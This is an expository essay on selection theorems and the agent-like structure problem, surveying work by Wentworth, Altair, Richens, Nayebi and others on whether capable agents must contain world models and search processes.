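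Wentworth first changed the setup so that the regulator has only imperfect data, X, and maximizes expected utility. If two values of X give the same probabilities for S, the decision problem is the same, and the simplest optimal regulator produces the same output for both. Its output then depends on X only through the posterior P(S|X), the distribution Bayes' rule gives for S once X is known. But a table that lists an output for every possible X could behave this way without representing any probabilities.

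To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth made the data arrive in two stages. The regulator sees X and stores a summary of it, M. Then it sees Y, which determines what decision it faces, and must act on M and Y alone.

Suppose X is a week of barometer readings, S is whether it will rain tomorrow, and Y is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the price were always 50 cents, M could be a single bit recording whether to buy. If the price could be anything, one bit would not be enough. At 65 cents, the regulator should buy if the readings imply a 70% chance of rain but not if they imply 60%, so M has to distinguish the two. Two sets of readings that both imply 60% lead to the same decision at every price, so a regulator that stores as little as possible gives them the same value of M. M therefore has exactly one value for each probability of rain.

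The general proof works the same way and gives

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′)

It requires that the regulator decides optimally, that the data arrive in stages, that the regulator stores as little as it can, and that the later decisions vary enough for any two different posteriors to lead to different optimal choices in at least one decision.

This is an advance on Conant and Ashby, but it assumes a good deal of structure. In Wentworth's diagram, a single channel, M, carries everything from X to the decision. He proves what information M must contain, but leaves open how the regulator encodes it. He called this bottleneck "somewhat-artificial" and wanted a version that replaced it with an explicit selection process. Adam Shimi, who analyzed the programme's methods in October 2021, went further and counted the theorem as a constraint on behavior, since it shows only that the agent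 must be able to remember the relevant data. I think Shimi is nearly right. The theorem does tell us what M contains inside the system, but only because it assumes that M is there.

Wentworth also listed his own equivalence between utility and description length as a "(very weak)" selection theorem. It leaves the interfaces arbitrary and has no embedding, because it doesn't explicitly involve an agent. He thought it could also describe the selection process itself, and he expected humans to have the kind of goal it uses, one defined over a model of the world.

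### Broad peaks and modular systems

Most existing selection theorems are about optimal designs. Wentworth expected the important new ones to be about optima that are broad, meaning that small changes to the design do little harm, and robust, meaning that small changes to the environment do little harm. Evolution and gradient descent have trouble finding narrow optima, and both work from limited samples of the environment.

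The need for robustness is one reason to expect selection to produce agents. A choice fixed during training has to suit every environment the system might meet, because it can't use what the system later observes. If the best action varies a lot, in ways that observations reveal, it is better to select a system that does its own optimizing after observing its environment.

Breadth might favor modularity, a division into parts that affect each other only through narrow interfaces. If a part has many more internal parameters than connections to the rest, many internal changes will leave the whole working as before. This argument is informal but reasonable. Wentworth added a calculation that seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. He measured breadth by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives at the peak and noted that interactions between parameters make it smaller. But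 a smaller determinant means a broader peak. For a peak shaped like −(x² + y² + 2cxy)/2, the area within a given height of the top is proportional to 1/√(1 − c²), so raising the interaction c from 0 to 0.9 multiplies that area by about 2.3.

Modularity also had no good definition to prove theorems about. Wentworth told AXRP that the usual measures, which treat a network as a graph and look for clusters, were "hacky". He expected that theorems based on the wrong definition would need strong assumptions to reach weak conclusions.

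### Does agent-like behavior require agent-like structure?

Scott Garrabrant had asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, and in 2022 Thomas Kwa turned a version of this question into a prize problem. The claim to be proved is that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes more strongly. Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who stated this claim precisely and proved it before Wentworth did, or who disproved it and proved a well-motivated weaker version. The prize was to shrink to zero over roughly a year.

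In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth explained what he would accept as a solution. A search process is a subsystem that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals or problems and returns a plan. It need not list and evaluate every action. A world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Apart from random noise, each must exchange information with the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs.

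He gave no credit for behavioral equivalence, so the coherence theorems and the original Good Regulator theorem do not qualify. The Gooder Regulator theorem would not be enough either, because it assumes the bottleneck and does not address search.

He also required more of a disproof than of a proof. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to cover all such frameworks, just as Gödel's argument about arithmetic carries over to any sufficiently expressive system. He particularly expected people to model agents as arbitrary computer programs and cite Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide what such programs do. He would not count this as a disproof, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. The asymmetry is reasonable for a problem nobody has yet stated precisely, but, as Wentworth acknowledged,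 it means that a counterexample may lead to a new wording rather than a refutation.

Flint, whose definition of optimization appeared earlier, soon suggested a pathogen that steers a whole population into coughing, and a species that spreads and remakes each environment it reaches. Neither a virus nor an individual animal of such a species needs to plan anything. Adam Jermyn replied that a fixed pathogen stops succeeding once people develop immunity or vaccines, so it doesn't steer robustly. A pathogen that evolves is a harder case, as is the spreading species. Jermyn thought natural selection has a sort of world model, in DNA adapted to the environment, and does a very short-sighted kind of planning, but he suspected that these might be the wrong concepts for it.

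Thane Ruthenis had meanwhile proposed adding "robustly" to the premise. The system to consider would then be one that could keep a room warm while a hostile civilization tried to cool it, rather than an ordinary thermostat. Wentworth said that he had always meant to include robustness and hadn't noticed that Kwa's wording left it out. The condition deals with the fixed pathogen, but it doesn't settle what to say about evolution.

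Flint's other objection used a planning algorithm. It starts with some plan, then repeatedly samples a number of possible world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better in the worlds that score well. Flint argued that it should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out its beliefs and then plans, even though it never stores those beliefs. The algorithm still evaluates models, but it shows that good performance alone can't guarantee a stored world model that is separate from planning. Since mixing modeling with planning generally takes more computation, Flint suggested asking whether the most efficient version must separate them.

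Shimi reached a related conclusion by considering selection processes. Any such process can be expected to produce some odd design that performs well without the structure in question, so a theorem about structure can at best cover most of the designs selected. He also pointed out that assuming a wider range of environments makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, because the real setting has to include that range too.

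In a largely enthusiastic review of the 2021 proposal, DragonGod questioned the category of "agent". A language model trained only to predict text is powerful but doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent, so a theory restricted to agents might miss the systems that matter. DragonGod preferred theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything an optimization process produces. This is a fair criticism of theorems that assume an agent from the start. It applies less to the agent-like structure problem, where the premise covers any system that steers the world and the conclusion is that such a system has the structure that makes it an agent.

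### The 2024 formalization and Wentworth's later work

A team led by Alex Altair tried to make the problem precise during AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, in early 2024. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes a policy, which may or may not be an agent, exchanging actions and observations with an environment step by step. The researcher runs every policy in a class through every environment in a class and keeps those that perform well enough overall. The environments must be varied because a policy with no interesting structure can do well in a narrow class of them. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy that always follows the left wall reaches the exit.

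A giant look-up table, with an action listed for every possible sequence of observations, could also pass. Altair's answer was to limit the length of a policy's description. With only two possible observations per step, a table for 30 steps needs about a billion rows. A policy that behaves equally well under a tight limit must somehow compress the table, and the hope is that the compression takes the form of a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. The limit must leave room for at least one real agent, because no good policy would fit if it were too tight.

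The goal is then a function f such that, for every policy π that survives,

agent structure of π ≥ f(t, δ, ℓ)

where t is how long the policy has run, δ is how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and ℓ is the limit on its length. Ideally f would rise toward the value for a perfect agent as t grows and as δ and ℓ shrink. Someone who knew a model's size, running time and performance could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have.

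Altair did not call this a conjecture, because several of its terms, including "agent structure", had no definition yet. Unlike Wentworth, he thought a disproof would be as exciting as a proof. The length limit is the most promising part, since it constrains the program and not only its behavior, and it fits Flint's suggestion about efficiency. However, Altair noted in a comment that the method would miss an agent hidden inside a policy if that agent had no effect on performance during the period measured. This gap matters for AI safety because *Selection Theorems* had offered the programme partly as a way to find unintended inner agents, and the method would miss one that waited until after that period to act.

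Wentworth's own work moved toward abstraction, the question of which features of an environment many different minds will use as concepts, and why. *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) reports that nearly everything else in the theory of agency becomes much easier with a workable definition of abstraction. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives the example that defining an agent that copies itself first requires saying what makes one thing a copy of another, given that no two bacteria match atom for atom. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he wrote that he now cared slightly less about the type signatures of values and slightly more about the architectures that selection tends to produce for pursuing them.

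What selection builds inside a system was still an open question at the end of 2025. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) calls for general laws about how patterns in the environment become fixed in trained or evolved systems, and describes the area as "wide open". Other researchers have taken up the name "selection theorems". Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses it for proofs that an agent needs a world model to perform well under uncertainty.

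## What has been proved about capable agents, 2024 to 2026

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Since then, some researchers have shown how to recover a model of the world from an agent's choices, and others have counted how many bits a successful agent's behavior must carry about the world. These theorems assume that an agent performs well and don't address how it was produced, so they are selection theorems only in Wentworth's looser sense.

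### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a world with finitely many states, which the agent can see in full. In each state the agent has at least two actions, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a table of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

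The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ measures regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random, but it makes no assumption about training or internal design.

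The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with some unknown probability. The robot must push the door 10 times, resetting it after each push, and may aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these results. Both require the same pushes, so the robot can improve its chances only by picking the more likely result.

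An optimal robot picks "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" once r reaches the median number of openings. If it switches at r = 3, the probability that the door opens on each push is between about 26% and 36%. More pushes narrow the range. The experimenter can estimate this probability from the robot's choices alone, without seeing the door. Repeating the procedure for every s, a and s′ fills in the whole table.

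An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. The theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) has the same bound at a depth of 901, so competence over long horizons can make up for a high failure rate. The bound is less informative for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.015, which exceeds the probability itself, so an agent within the bound could treat the event as impossible.

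Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated the experiment ten times. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average. Their mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 4%. This suggests that the theorem's premise is stronger than necessary, at least in a world this small.

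Agents that pursue only one-step goals don't need a model of this kind. To open the door in one move, the robot only has to know whether pushing is more likely to work than pulling, and its choice doesn't reveal how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a partial estimate of the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals.

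### Average performance, hidden states and memory

The guarantee above requires good performance on every goal. Nayebi requires only low average regret over a set of test goals, and allows agents to randomize their choices. For example, in a bet where one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse option with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate. An average regret of 3% on such bets therefore means the agent chooses wrongly at most 4% of the time. Mistakes on bets close to 50–50 add little regret, so an agent can make many of them and still have low average regret.

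The resulting bound on the average error has one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another that is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink as n grows. Longer goals therefore can't make up for poor performance, although they could when the regret bound applied to every goal.

Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the full state of the world. In these tests, the agent bets yes or no on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. Suppose two corridors look the same, but the door at the end is unlocked 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. If the agent's memory doesn't record which corridor it entered, it has to bet the same way in both, and its regret averages 37.5% however it bets. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes the corridors.

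Yes-or-no bets still can't reveal an agent's exact probabilities, since the agent should bet yes whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that this ambiguity can remain even when the agent bets perfectly. It disappears if the tests let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. Varying the lottery's odds serves the same purpose as varying the ticket price in the rain example of Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem.

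One corollary bears on Wentworth's hope of deriving modularity. If the tests come in separate blocks, low regret requires "informational modularity", meaning that memory keeps the distinctions that matter within each block. A single undivided memory could do this, so the corollary doesn't imply that the agent has separate parts. All the conclusions also depend on the tests. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

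Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original recovery procedure to random choices and hidden states when δ is below 1/2. The paper also shows that for non-random agents in fully visible worlds, goals with two alternative sequences are enough for recovery, with an error of order (log n)/n. In the hidden-state version, the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

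### How much information it takes to reduce entropy

A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 concerns a single action. Let X be the state of the world before the action, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The mutual information I(X;A) is the number of bits that knowing the action tells an observer about the starting state. It is zero for a "blind" agent, one whose action doesn't depend on the state. The theorem is

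H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind agent could achieve from any starting distribution.

Suppose an agent may flip or leave alone a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Flipping it without looking can't make it more predictable, so B = 0. An agent that looks at the bit and flips it only if it is 1 always ends with 0. This removes 1 bit of entropy, and the agent's action carries 1 bit of information about the starting state. If the agent misreads the bit 10% of the time, both figures fall to 0.531 bits. In this example, each bit of entropy removed requires exactly one bit of information.

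The proof sorts the cases by the action taken. Among the cases where the agent chose a particular action a, it behaves just like a blind agent that always chooses a, though the starting states in those cases have their own distribution. The entropy reduction within each group is therefore at most B. Averaging over the groups gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

Adding I(X;A) to both sides turns H(X|A) into H(X), and H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y|A), so the theorem follows.

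This is also why B has to cover every starting distribution. One example is a lock with a five-bit code, which resets to all zeros if the agent enters the current code and jumps to a random nonzero code otherwise. If the code starts as one of two equally likely nonzero values, an agent that sees it removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information, while the best blind guess raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. The theorem would therefore be false if B counted only blind agents facing those two codes.

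The bound can be loose. Suppose instead that a wrong entry leaves the code unchanged and all 32 codes are equally likely. The agent sees four of the five bits and guesses that the fifth is 1. It removes 2.17 bits of entropy, and B is 1, so the theorem shows that the agent uses at least 1.17 bits, while it in fact uses 4.

### From entropy to goals

Entropy is only one part of Wentworth's objective, and an agent can lower it by making a bad outcome certain. Replacing the entropy reduction with the gain in expected utility, or equivalently the saving in expected code length, gives an inequality that is true but useless. Expected utility gain is an average over pairs of starting state and action, and some pair has the largest gain. If the world starts in that state, a blind agent that always takes that action achieves the largest gain possible. An agent with more information cannot do better,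 so the inequality would hold without the mutual information term.

In the one-bit example, suppose the agent gets 1 unit of utility if the bit ends as 0 and nothing otherwise. A blind agent that always flips the bit gains 1 unit if the bit starts as 1. The agent that looks at a random bit gains only half a unit on average, because half the time the bit is already 0.

A weaker statement holds if the starting distribution stays fixed. Suppose the agent beats the best blind agent by a fraction g of the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, then implies that the agent's action must carry at least 2g² nats of information about the state. For the random bit, g is 1/2, so the minimum is about 0.72 bits, and the agent uses 1 bit. The scale factor α doesn't affect this minimum because g is a ratio.

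A 2026 extension of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem measures distance from a goal instead. For each starting state, the goal is a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent's loss is the KL divergence from the goal to the outcomes it actually produces, averaged over starting states. In the simplest case, the theorem compares the agent with a blurred copy that takes the same actions equally often but ignores the state:

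I(X;A) ≥ (loss of the blurred copy) − (loss of the agent) − (a correction)

The correction is zero when the agent's loss is zero, so an agent that meets its goal exactly must carry at least as many bits about the state as the loss of the best blind agent. A second theorem gives an iterative method for calculating that blind loss if every outcome the goal calls for is possible in every state.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the goal is to go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. A blind agent can do no better than guess, and its loss is 1 bit. An agent that always gets it right must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The original theorem gives no useful bound here, because a blind agent can also make the outcome completely predictable by always staying at home and so failing every time.

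The extension covers only part of Wentworth's KL form, because its loss is KL(goal || actual), while utility maximization with entropy held fixed minimizes KL(actual || target). Both divergences are zero when the match is perfect, so the result for exact success holds in either order. For an ordinary utility maximizer, as in the three-state example, one divergence can be small while the other is infinite. The theorem therefore applies to agents that reproduce a target distribution, which most utility maximizers do not do.

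### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

The mutual information in these theorems is about the current state of the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure information about the rules for how that state changes. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning which policy is optimal for a given reward gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

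The argument uses a symmetry between policies: swapping the consequences of two policies' actions in every state where they differ turns any environment in which one is optimal into an environment in which the other is. Each of the mⁿ possible policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal thus narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, or about a million in the example. This factor is the same for any non-constant reward that depends only on the state, with or without discounting of future rewards.

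Writing the policy down also takes twenty bits, since it specifies one of four actions for each of ten states. Every bit of the policy is therefore informative, but no policy of this form could convey more. The environment has 360 independent transition probabilities, so the policy is a very rough guide to it. The result also depends on the uniform prior, or at least on one that doesn't change if the actions are relabelled. An observer who already expected the same action to be best in almost every state would learn less.

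The count applies even to a policy that takes the same action in all ten states. A device with no sensors or memory could carry out this policy, yet an observer who learned that the policy was optimal would gain the full 20 bits. That information comes from learning that the policy is optimal, whatever goes on inside the device, so Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model must take.

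### Extracting a model and using one

None of these results solves the agent-like structure problem, because a solution would have to establish that the system contains a separate world model and a search process. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use". Their procedure recovers the true dynamics of the environment, which may differ from whatever model the agent acts on. The procedure might also miss what an agent knows if the agent has an excellent model but plans badly.

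The procedure can extract an accurate model from a system even if no part of that system predicts anything. For the 20-state world with n = 101, the proof requires competence on only about 200,000 either-or goals. A look-up table listing the right first choice for each goal, together with fixed directions for getting from state to state, would meet this requirement.

The example also suggests what form a theorem about structure might take. For each transition, the table's entries switch from one choice to the other at a single point, so 2,000 switching points could replace the 200,000 entries. Each switching point is in effect an estimate of a transition probability, so the compressed table is close to a world model. Altair's limit on the length of a policy would favor this compression, but none of the theorems here includes such a limit.

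Nayebi comes closest to a claim about internals, because the corridor result concerns what memory must keep. But the theorem doesn't determine how an agent organizes that memory. Memory there means whatever summary of the past the agent's choices depend on, so a complete log of past observations would qualify.

None of this work proves that a capable agent uses a search process. In Nayebi's tests for hidden states, the agent only places a bet, and the test fixes the actions that follow. In Cifuentes's hidden-state proof, the optimal policy makes one informed choice and then moves at random. Because the goals have no deadline, random movement eventually reaches every state the policy needs. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might change that.

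The theorems also take the agent's goals as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure infers a model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, but someone looking for unintended goals in a trained system may have only its behavior. A robot that never pushes a door may want it to stay shut, or may want it open and have learned that pushing doesn't work.
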